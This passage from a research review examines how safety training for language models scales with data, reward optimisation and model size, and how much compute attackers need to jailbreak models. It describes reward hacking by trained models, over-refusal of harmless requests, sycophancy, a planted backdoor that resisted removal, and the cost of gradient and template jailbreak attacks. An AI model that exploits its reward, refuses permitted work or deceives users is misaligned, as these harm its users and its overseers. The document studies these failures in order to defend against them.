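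Activation also can't supply facts that a model lacks, which fits the slow improvement that Tan and colleagues found on fact-dependent prompts.

### Why activated refusal may be shallow

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training in Llama 2 and Gemma models mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A few examples can teach a model to open with a refusal, but that gives it little guidance if it starts answering instead. *AlphaAlign* (2025) similarly argues that ordinary safety training teaches refusal shortcuts and makes little use of what the model has learned about harm.

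Xie and colleagues found such shortcuts in their models, whose answers to borderline prompts often repeated stock phrases from the training data. However, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that surface changes account for much but not all of alignment. The rest involves reasoning and the use of context, which a model needs to tell a disguised attack from a harmless question.

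Xie and colleagues' results on a fourth test, BeaverTails, show that the improvement can be narrow. The model trained on the full R1-Act set gave safe answers to 98.4% of prompts in the three main tests, but harmful answers to 40.0% of BeaverTails prompts, down from 55.1% before training. A different automatic judge scored BeaverTails, which may account for part of the gap. The model trained on only ten R1-Act examples gave harmful answers to 28.8% of BeaverTails prompts, perhaps because it refused more prompts of every kind.

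## What more preference data and reinforcement learning add

A few example answers can teach a model to refuse without teaching it much about harm. Preference training and reinforcement learning use judgments of answers that models have generated, so a developer can keep training after running out of good answers to imitate. The gains still flatten, and too much optimisation against a reward model makes the answers worse. Most of the evidence is about general quality, such as following instructions or solving maths problems. In this section, only OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards and a comparison of preference datasets measured safety.

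### Why a rising reward can mean worse answers

A reward model only approximates people's judgments, and heavy optimisation against it favours answers that it overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times and a small reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", at 0.23, while the highest-scoring of 100 was a nonsensical answer about a tornado, at 0.90.

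Studying this across many prompts required far more human judgments than the researchers could afford. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment and called its scores the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller reward models. When they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

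Random error explains part of the gap. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error both follow bell curves. Picking the answers with the highest scores then partly selects for errors that raised the score. If quality has variance V and the error has variance E, each extra point of score adds V/(V + E) points of quality on average. When E is a quarter of V, that is 0.8 points. This kind of error makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make the answers worse on average.

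Gao and colleagues think the eventual fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. A safety reward model could overreward caution in the same way, as Meta's may have done when it rewarded a needless warning about a dessert.

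### Where the peak comes

The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model had moved from its starting point. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the trained model's answers. At a KL of 6, a typical answer has become about 400 times more probable, because e^6 ≈ 403.

With d = √KL and the gold reward R starting at zero, two formulas fitted the results:

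- choosing the best of n answers: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's faults offset that help. Each method has its own values of a and b. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

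The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For the best of n, R = ad − bd², so the slope is a − 2bd and the peak is at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b. This is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, which puts the peak at

d = e^(a/b − 1), where R = b·e^(a/b − 1).

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL is 6.25. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. In the table, each row after the first uses four times as much compute as the one above.

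| Answers per prompt | KL | Gold reward | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | +0.32 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.15 | +0.16 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 | +0.08 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1.25 | +0.03 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 1.24 | −0.01 |
| 16,384 | 8.70 | 1.21 | −0.03 |

Returns diminish long before they turn negative. With 64 answers, the developer gets 92% of the greatest possible gain using less than 5% of the resources needed to reach the peak. Stopping early therefore gives up little of the gain and lowers the risk of overshooting.

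The reinforcement learning formula is much more sensitive to the quality of the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, when d = 4.5. If a better reward model lowers b by one-eighth, to 0.35, the peak rises by a quarter, to 2.24, and moves out to d = 6.4. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models did lower b and left a almost unchanged.

Many developers reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the KL. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

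Another remedy is to collect new judgments on the updated model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the formula after k rounds becomes

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

With k rounds, the formula's peak is k times as far from the start and k times as high, so each round would add as much as the one before. Returns would then not diminish, but this can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once each round covered too short a distance.

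Direct preference optimisation is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

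All of these experiments measured general quality, and the gold reward itself came from a model. They show how optimisation can exploit a flawed reward, but a developer can't use them to predict when a particular safety reward will stop working.

### More comparisons for the reward model

More preference data makes the reward model more accurate, which lets the developer optimise against it further before quality falls. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Beyond that number, adding comparisons improved the reward models steadily. The comparisons had to be new, since four passes through the same data did no better than one.

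Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how quickly the benefit diminishes. They treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of N such draws is, on average, roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Since M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, they can't help a developer find anything much better than the best of 2M draws. Optimisation is also limited by the distance the model may move, which gives

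greatest gain ∝ √min(ln M, K),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is much smaller than ln M, some of the data goes to waste, and if it is much larger, the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The permitted KL should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

When data is the limit, this curve is very flat. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the maximum possible gain by less than 4%. To double the maximum gain from 1,000 comparisons, ln M has to quadruple, which takes 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion.

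Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best result. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but a straight line in M explained only 57%. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger reward models. The same general pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and did not train a new model on the rewards. They also again measured general quality.

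Safety results depend heavily on which comparisons the developer uses. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and used the RewardBench benchmark to test how often each model preferred the better of two answers. On the benchmark's safety questions, 10,000 comparisons from the safety dataset SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding more data from the same source often left the RewardBench score unchanged and sometimes lowered it.

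Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset kept improving for longer. Reward models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. Accuracy fell little until the researchers had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget would gain more from relevant prompts than from paying a second annotator to check every label.

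These figures measure the reward models' accuracy, not the behaviour of a model trained with them. Reversing labels also pushed the reward models' predictions towards 50–50, which accuracy doesn't capture. If a reward model scores the right answer only slightly higher than the wrong one, other quirks in its scores could easily outweigh that difference during reinforcement learning.

### More prompts and more answers per prompt

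Once the reward model is fixed, a developer can train on more prompts or sample more answers to each one. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tried both with GLM4-9B, a Chinese open model, using more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on most maths and coding tests rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving.

The table shows the average score on five tests of maths, science, coding and general knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.7.

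| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Sampling four times as many answers added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. The larger reward model with four answers did better than the smaller one with 16. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model did better, possibly because the larger one had learned more of the noise in people's preferences. Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight answers per prompt and a moderate number of good prompts.

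They also found that, for the same number of training examples, using more maths questions helped the reward model more than using more solutions to the same questions.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger attempt to add prompts, in which ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million. Overall performance did not improve, and it peaked after about 3,500 training steps before declining. The reward model had scored the answers to about 90% of the new prompts as better than the reference answers. When the researchers read these answers, they found that many were worse than the reference answers and contained phrasing that inflated the score.

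They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, about 500,000, and added these to the original million. This raised the larger model's overall score on a difficult set of tests from 34.0 to 35.1. The smaller model's performance fell when they kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts.

The result shows that using half of a large prompt collection can be worse than using a tenth of it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. The researchers ranked the prompts by reward, so each increase also added prompts with higher scores, which were the most open to exploitation.

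The source of the reward also affected how long training remained useful. When a program could check the answer, for instance by running code, performance improved throughout training. When a reward model compared answers to a known correct one, performance improved until about step 2,800. When the reward model had no correct answer to compare with, performance peaked at about step 2,100 and then declined. ByteDance's tests did not cover safety, but most safety judgments have no single correct answer, so safety rewards are probably among those that stop helping earliest.

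New rounds of feedback can repair an exploited reward model, as Gao and colleagues' formula suggests. But Shen, Liu and colleagues report that the trained model's answers became less varied as training went on, which they regard as a separate limit. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, its developer has little to compare when collecting new preference data.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

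Rewards that a program can check allow much longer training, and researchers have begun to predict where it will level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, after an amount of compute C with the curve

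R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

Rearranging the formula gives the effort to target. To achieve a share f of the possible gain, the developer needs

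C = C_mid·(f/(1 − f))^(1/B).

With B = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes 9 times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 99 times. With B = 2, the multiples are 3 and about 10. If the target is above A, no amount of compute will reach it.

Choices about the training method could therefore matter more than a larger budget. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the order of the training data mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a short pilot run can favour the wrong method unless the developer fits the whole curve. ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues assembled from the best choices, had a higher ceiling than the four established recipes they compared it with. A larger model also raised the ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM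 Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the larger model in these experiments overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

A developer in the middle of a training run may be unable to tell whether the ceiling is close. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the ceiling usually appears later than most developers can afford to train. Before then, a formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount fits about as well as one with a ceiling. Both formulas predicted maths scores reliably up to about twice the compute already used, with more error for coding and planning.

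These curves describe reasoning, mostly in maths. If safety training followed the same formula, A would be the highest achievable rate of safe answers, and a developer whose method levelled off at 99% could not reach 99.9% by training longer. But if the model can exploit the safety reward, the rate of safe answers might peak and then decline, which this curve can't represent.

### Rule-based rewards for safety

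OpenAI tested a safety reward that depends less on human comparisons. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke its policy into short statements that a language model can check, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". For the question "How do I kill a person?", the ideal answer apologises briefly and declines without a lecture. For the weeds question, the ideal answer helps. The total reward is

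R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is mostly the grader's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal answers outscored poor ones.

They compared this with the usual approach of adding human safety comparisons to the reward model's data. Their first attempt at the usual approach produced a model that refused every harmless prompt in the test. Safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons, but it contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers, and the model learned to exploit this error during reinforcement learning. The researchers fixed the problem by adding examples in which refusals of harmless prompts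 were ranked low, and used the corrected version for the comparison below.

| Training | Disallowed content, human review (%) | Over-refusal, human review (%) | Disallowed content, unsafe prompts from real chats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 30.7 |
| Human safety data added | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The human review mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so the last column is closer to a violation rate. On the unsafe prompts, the rule-based model produced disallowed content about 20 times as often as the other safety method when scored by Mu and colleagues' own grader, and about four times as often (4.8% versus 1.2%) when scored by Llama Guard. Mu and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as comparably safe. The rule-based model's advantage is that it refused far fewer harmless requests.

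The researchers then varied how many of their roughly 6,700 safety-related prompts a smaller model saw during reinforcement learning. With more prompts, safety generally improved and over-refusal rose slightly. Refusal style, meaning how often refusals took the ideal form, improved the most. Some of the benefit of extra safety prompts was therefore that refusals became more polite and brief, which a violation rate doesn't measure.

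Over-refusal probably rose so little because the prompts included about as many harmless requests as requests the model should refuse outright, and the reward penalised refusing the harmless ones. When the researchers changed that balance, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. As in supervised fine-tuning, the model's behaviour depended on the mixture of prompts as well as their number.

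Using a larger grader reduced over-refusal without the same trade-off, as safety stayed about the same. The smallest grader judged the statements correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest. Models trained with small graders mostly learned to refuse.

The method also needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. When they instead trained a reward model on 518 answers from the human safety data, the resulting model was somewhat less safe and refused more harmless requests. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets, but a few hundred labels seem more useful for correcting a grader than for training a reward model from scratch.

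## How model size and attackers' compute change the effort needed

The experiments so far mostly follow one model as its training grows. But developers also keep building larger models, and attackers can use more compute to break them. Where researchers have varied model size, larger models have usually needed fewer safety examples, but each example takes more compute to train on. The total compute needed for safety training has therefore tended to rise with model size, while falling as a share of pretraining compute. Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers and two-choice questions, and it gives little reason to expect protection against harms that the training doesn't cover.

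### Comparing the exponent with 1

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, describes the effort to target with the formula

B(N) = a·N^k,

where N is the number of parameters, B is the effort in data or compute, and a sets the overall scale. The exponent k determines how fast the effort grows with the model. If the developer's budget is proportional to N, the share of it that goes on safety training is B/N, which is proportional to N^(k − 1). The table shows what happens when a model becomes 100 times larger.

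| k | Effort needed | Share of a budget proportional to N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls to a hundredth |
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | Falls to a tenth |
| 1 | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | Rises tenfold |

Safety training therefore takes a smaller share of the budget as models grow if k is below 1, and a larger share if k is above 1. This threshold depends on how fast the budget grows. A developer who increases pretraining data in proportion to parameters has a compute budget proportional to N², so safety training's share stays constant at k = 2. If the budget pays for a fixed number of annotators, k has to be zero or less for safety training to stay within it.

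The exponent k also depends on whether effort is measured in examples or compute. Training on one token takes about 6N operations, so for examples of similar length, k is one higher for compute than for examples. If models of every size need 1,000 examples, k is 0 for examples and 1 for compute.

An exponent also applies only to a particular behaviour, training method and test. Canale recommends that the target include limits on over-refusal and lost ability.

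### Fewer attacked examples but more compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model and then trains it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. They turned ten models from the open Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. One task was to separate spam from ordinary email. Classifiers simplified measurement because their answers are either right or wrong, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified inputs that the model got wrong after the attack.

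Before adversarial training, size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Each round of adversarial training added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but more total compute.

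The larger models' advantage came partly from their starting point. Howe and colleagues found that large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that was harder to fool at the start stayed ahead but did not widen its lead. Larger models generalised better to a slightly altered attack, while some small models stopped improving against it. Training did not reliably protect any of the models when the attack changed more substantially.

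### When both sides double their compute

For each model size, Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. If D is the defender's compute and A is the attacker's, their results on the spam task roughly follow

A ∝ D^s,

with s below 1 at every size. Suppose that s is 0.5. When the defender doubles D, the attacker needs only 41% more compute to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles therefore comes out ahead, and making the attack ten times as expensive takes 100 times as much defence compute. Adversarial training has diminishing returns in this sense even while the attack success rate is still falling.

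The exponent describes how the defender's and attacker's compute grow, but not which is larger. The defender trains once, while the attacker spends compute on every input. In one example on the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used about a tenth as much compute per input as the adversarial training used in total. The training could quickly be worth the compute against an attacker who needs thousands of successes, but it helps much less if one success is enough to cause serious harm.

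As the models grew, attacking them took more compute relative to defending them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than defending it, though none of their models had reached that point.

### The same results as a share of pretraining

Canale estimated k from Howe and colleagues' public data, and registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The main analysis covered Pythia spam classifiers of eight sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each size. The target was to cut the attack success rate to 10% or less and keep it there at the next checkpoint, while losing no more than two points of ordinary accuracy. All 16 runs reached the target.

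| Measure of effort | Exponent | Change from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | −0.42 | About 12 times fewer |
| Defence compute | 0.60 | About 33 times more |
| Share of pretraining compute | −0.40 | From about 0.3% to 0.03% |

Howe and colleagues called larger models less compute-efficient because total compute rises with model size, as in the second row. Canale concludes that scaling helps because the largest model needs only 33 times as much defence compute as the smallest, though it has about 340 times as many parameters.

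This is also compatible with the finding that attackers gain when both sides double their compute. That finding comes from fixing the model and running the attack for longer, whereas Canale varies the model and keeps the number of attack steps the same. The compute for each step is proportional to N, so attacking the largest model takes about 340 times as much compute as attacking the smallest.

A simple formula can accommodate both results. Suppose that the attacker's compute for a fixed success rate is

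A = c·N^u·D^s.

With the number of steps fixed, A is proportional to N, so D must be proportional to N^((1 − u)/s). If s = 0.5 and u = 0.7, this gives Canale's exponent of 0.60. An attacker still gains when both sides double their compute on the same model, because s is below 1. These values of s and u are only illustrative, but they show that the defender can benefit from a larger model and still fall behind an attacker who uses more compute.

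The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. Changing the target to 5% or 20% gave estimates of 0.58 and 0.47, and three other tasks gave estimates between 0.35 and 0.49, though one of those was too uncertain to classify. However, the original experiment trained small models for up to 60 rounds against attacks that gained strength slowly, and the largest for as few as five. This may have overstated the effort small models need, which would lower k. The four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

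The type of training mattered more than its amount. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on a much weaker attack, no classifier got the stronger attack's success rate down to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. No amount of training with that method is known to reach the target, so its exponent can't be estimated.

### Correcting models with up to 72 billion parameters

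Canale then ran a second preregistered study on behaviours closer to those of chat assistants. It used the base versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training recipe for each behaviour was the same at every size, and every test question had two possible answers.

The first test measured how often the model chose a false answer, which is a measure of truthfulness, not honesty. The second covered stated dispositions, such as whether the model said it would accept an offer of power. The third measured sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to choose the answer that matches the user's stated opinion. The sycophancy training taught the model to give the same answer it had given when the user expressed no opinion.

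| Behaviour | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Target | Compute exponent k | Interval used for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fell from 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions | Stayed between 37% and 48% | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreement with the user | Rose from 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. According to the fitted curves, correcting its false answers takes about 0.8 times as much compute, and correcting its stated dispositions takes about 11 times as much. Relative to model size, both take less compute as models grow. For sycophancy the figure is about 83 times, but the interval includes values above and below 1, so Canale classifies the result as undetermined.

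Sycophancy became much more common as the models grew, but the estimated effort needed to correct it did not rise faster than model size. The largest models agreed with the user almost every time, yet a few hundred examples were usually enough to stop them. How often a model shows a behaviour before training can therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed to change it.

The sycophancy result also shows how much a single run can matter. In the registered analysis, the 72-billion-parameter model had only one run, which needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale later added two runs with different random seeds, and each needed only 128 to 256. The exponent fell to 0.83, and the apparent jump in the number of examples needed at the largest size mostly disappeared, though the result was still undetermined.

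Training on one behaviour sometimes improved another. Training for truthfulness reduced risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14. Sycophancy training barely affected either. Correcting several behaviours together may therefore take less training than the separate estimates suggest.

The fourth test used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Canale planted it in five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and then tried to remove it. When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it at every size. When none did, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models. In the two largest, it still worked on most prompts that contained the trigger.

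In those four models, at least 16 times as much data failed to do what a small set of relevant examples had done. This is an extreme case of the coverage problem described earlier, and increasing model size did not solve it. But the test probably exaggerates how durable a natural fault would be, because Canale put the backdoor in a separate set of weights and froze them, so the safety training could counteract it but not edit it. Each combination of model size and training data also had only one run.

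### Why the exponents may not hold for larger models

The exponents summarise the whole range of model sizes, but the effort needed rose faster towards the top of it. When the fit includes only models with at least 7 billion parameters, the estimated exponent increases from −0.05 to 0.63 for truthfulness and from 0.48 to 0.59 for dispositions. Curved fits give slopes at 72 billion parameters of 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions, with wide intervals. The effort needed may therefore grow roughly in proportion to model size at the top of the range, although it grew more slowly than model size over the range as a whole.

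Canale shows that this happens whenever the total effort is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. Suppose an easy part of the problem takes 100·N^0.3 units of effort and a hard part takes N^1.2, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

| Size (billions) | Easy part | Hard part | Total | Slope at this size | Total divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.31 | 101 |
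| 10 | 200 | 16 | 215 | 0.37 | 22 |
| 100 | 398 | 251 | 649 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 794 | 3,981 | 4,775 | 1.05 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,585 | 63,096 | 64,681 | 1.18 | 6.5 |

A developer who drew a line through the effort needed at 1 and 100 billion parameters would estimate k at 0.40. For a model with 10,000 billion parameters, this would underestimate the effort by a factor of about 15. The hard part adds very little to the effort for small models but makes up nearly all of it for large enough ones. The earlier example of common and rare failures works the same way, with the amount of data in place of model size.

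The smallest model could also account for some of the curve. It lost general ability during training, so it met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. The extra effort it needed makes larger models look better by comparison. Canale repeated these two tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and again found exponents below 1, at −0.53 and 0.30. Without the smallest Qwen3 model, the truthfulness result held, but the exponent for dispositions rose to 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20, which includes 1.

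The truthfulness result has a different weakness because it depends on the choice of target. The largest Qwen2.5 model started with 12% false answers and had to remove two percentage points to reach 10%, whereas the smallest started at 53% and had to remove 43. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. (The 0.09 differs from −0.05 because this comparison didn't require the model to stay below the target at the next checkpoint.) Much of the apparent saving seems to come from what larger models learned in pretraining, and less from their being easier to correct. A developer who has to meet a fixed target still benefits from the better starting point.

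For stated dispositions, where all the models started at similar rates, the relative target lowered the exponent only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44.

The training also differed from a developer's usual process. Canale used low-rank training, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, equal to 0.3% of the parameters in the largest model. The tests compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, so some of the improvement could come from learning the format. A model that chooses "decline" when given two options might still accept power when it writes a free answer or carries out a task. The pilot also set no limit on over-refusal, which two-choice questions can't measure.

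The effort estimates cover training but leave out the work of finding failures and testing, which took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. If failures become harder to find as models grow, the total effort could rise faster than N even when k for training is well below 1.

Canale alone wrote both studies and the Qwen3 replication. The registered plans and public code make it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results, but another group would need to test free-form answers and ordinary fine-tuning before developers could use these exponents for planning.

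### How the right mixture depends on size

Meta's experience with Llama 3 in 2024 provides some evidence from ordinary safety fine-tuning. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. Meta trained both sizes on many different data mixtures and compared the resulting violation and over-refusal rates. The larger model was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones, so it could balance the two rates better.

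This fits Gupta and colleagues' results with a smaller Llama model. A small model may need more refusals to become safe, and then more borderline examples to reduce the needless refusals that result. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta used different safety mixtures for different model sizes in preference training too, and found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their quantity.

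A larger model can need a smaller share of safety data and still take more compute to train on it. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model needs half as many safety examples as the smaller model. Each example takes 8.75 times as much compute, so the total is about 4.4 times as high. If total compute grows as model size to the power k, then k is 0.68 here. Meta's report gives no such exponent, and two sizes would be too few to show whether it was constant. A developer who tunes the data mixture on a small model and copies it to a large one may use more refusal examples than necessary.

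Size can't substitute for good training, however. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and models with the same base but different post-training. It concludes that post-training largely determines a model's balance between safety and usefulness, though very small models may lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour. If so, the smallest models could distort any estimate of k, as they seem to have done in Canale's pilot.

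### What a larger model costs an attacker

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models are harder to attack by measuring how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to ten attempts per request. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 chat models under two attacks. One is gradient-based and needs access to the model's weights, and the other uses ready-made templates and needs much less compute.

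| Model | Gradient attack: success (%) | Gradient attack: compute to 50% (trillion operations) | Template attack: success (%) | Template attack: compute to 50% (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 99 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| 3B | 81 | 174 | 98 | 13 |
| 7B | 73 | 400 | 94 | 23 |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but the largest model was also about 15 times larger. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from running a bigger model, and relatively little from needing more attempts. Howe and colleagues likewise found that attacks on their Qwen2.5 classifiers took a similar number of steps at every model size.

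Against the larger model, the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much compute and still succeeded 94% of the time. That total includes a judge of fixed size, so the compute for running the target model alone rose by a larger factor. Even so, an attacker with a choice of methods would use the template attack because it takes less compute, and the larger model offered very little protection against it.

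Attackers can also avoid the compute needed to optimise an attack on a large model by optimising it on a smaller one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised the gradient attack on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused the results against Qwen3-8B, where it succeeded on 15% of the requests. That is far below 50%, but most of the computation ran on a model a sixteenth of the size. The prediction that defence will eventually take less compute than attack relies partly on larger targets requiring more compute to attack, and attacks that transfer between models weaken that relationship.

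### Robustness can fall in later training stages

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, at each stage of its training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. They added a third attack, in which another language model revises the request after each failure. The first three columns of results show success rates within ten attempts.

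| Training stage | Gradient (%) | Revised requests (%) | Templates (%) | Compute to 50% with templates (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31 | 42 | 50 | 52 |
| Preference training | 52 | 75 | 67 | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 54 | 79 | 90 | 26 |

The supervised stage made every attack much less successful, but the later stages undid part of that improvement. After the final stage, the template attack succeeded almost as often as it had against the base model, though it still needed nearly three times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate. A developer who tested only the finished model could wrongly conclude that the supervised safety data had little effect.

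This differs from diminishing returns to safety data because the later stages also served other purposes. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for passing or failing a task may have made careful refusals less of a priority. They didn't retrain the model to test either explanation. Some of the supervised model's robustness could also have come from over-refusal.

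They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received reinforcement learning specifically for safety.

| Attack | Success, original (%) | Success, safety-trained (%) | Compute to 50%, original (trillion operations) | Compute to 50%, safety-trained (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised requests | 98 | 75 | 31 | 45 |
| Templates | 86 | 83 | 21 | 25 |
| Gradient | 36 | 67 | Not reached | 189 |

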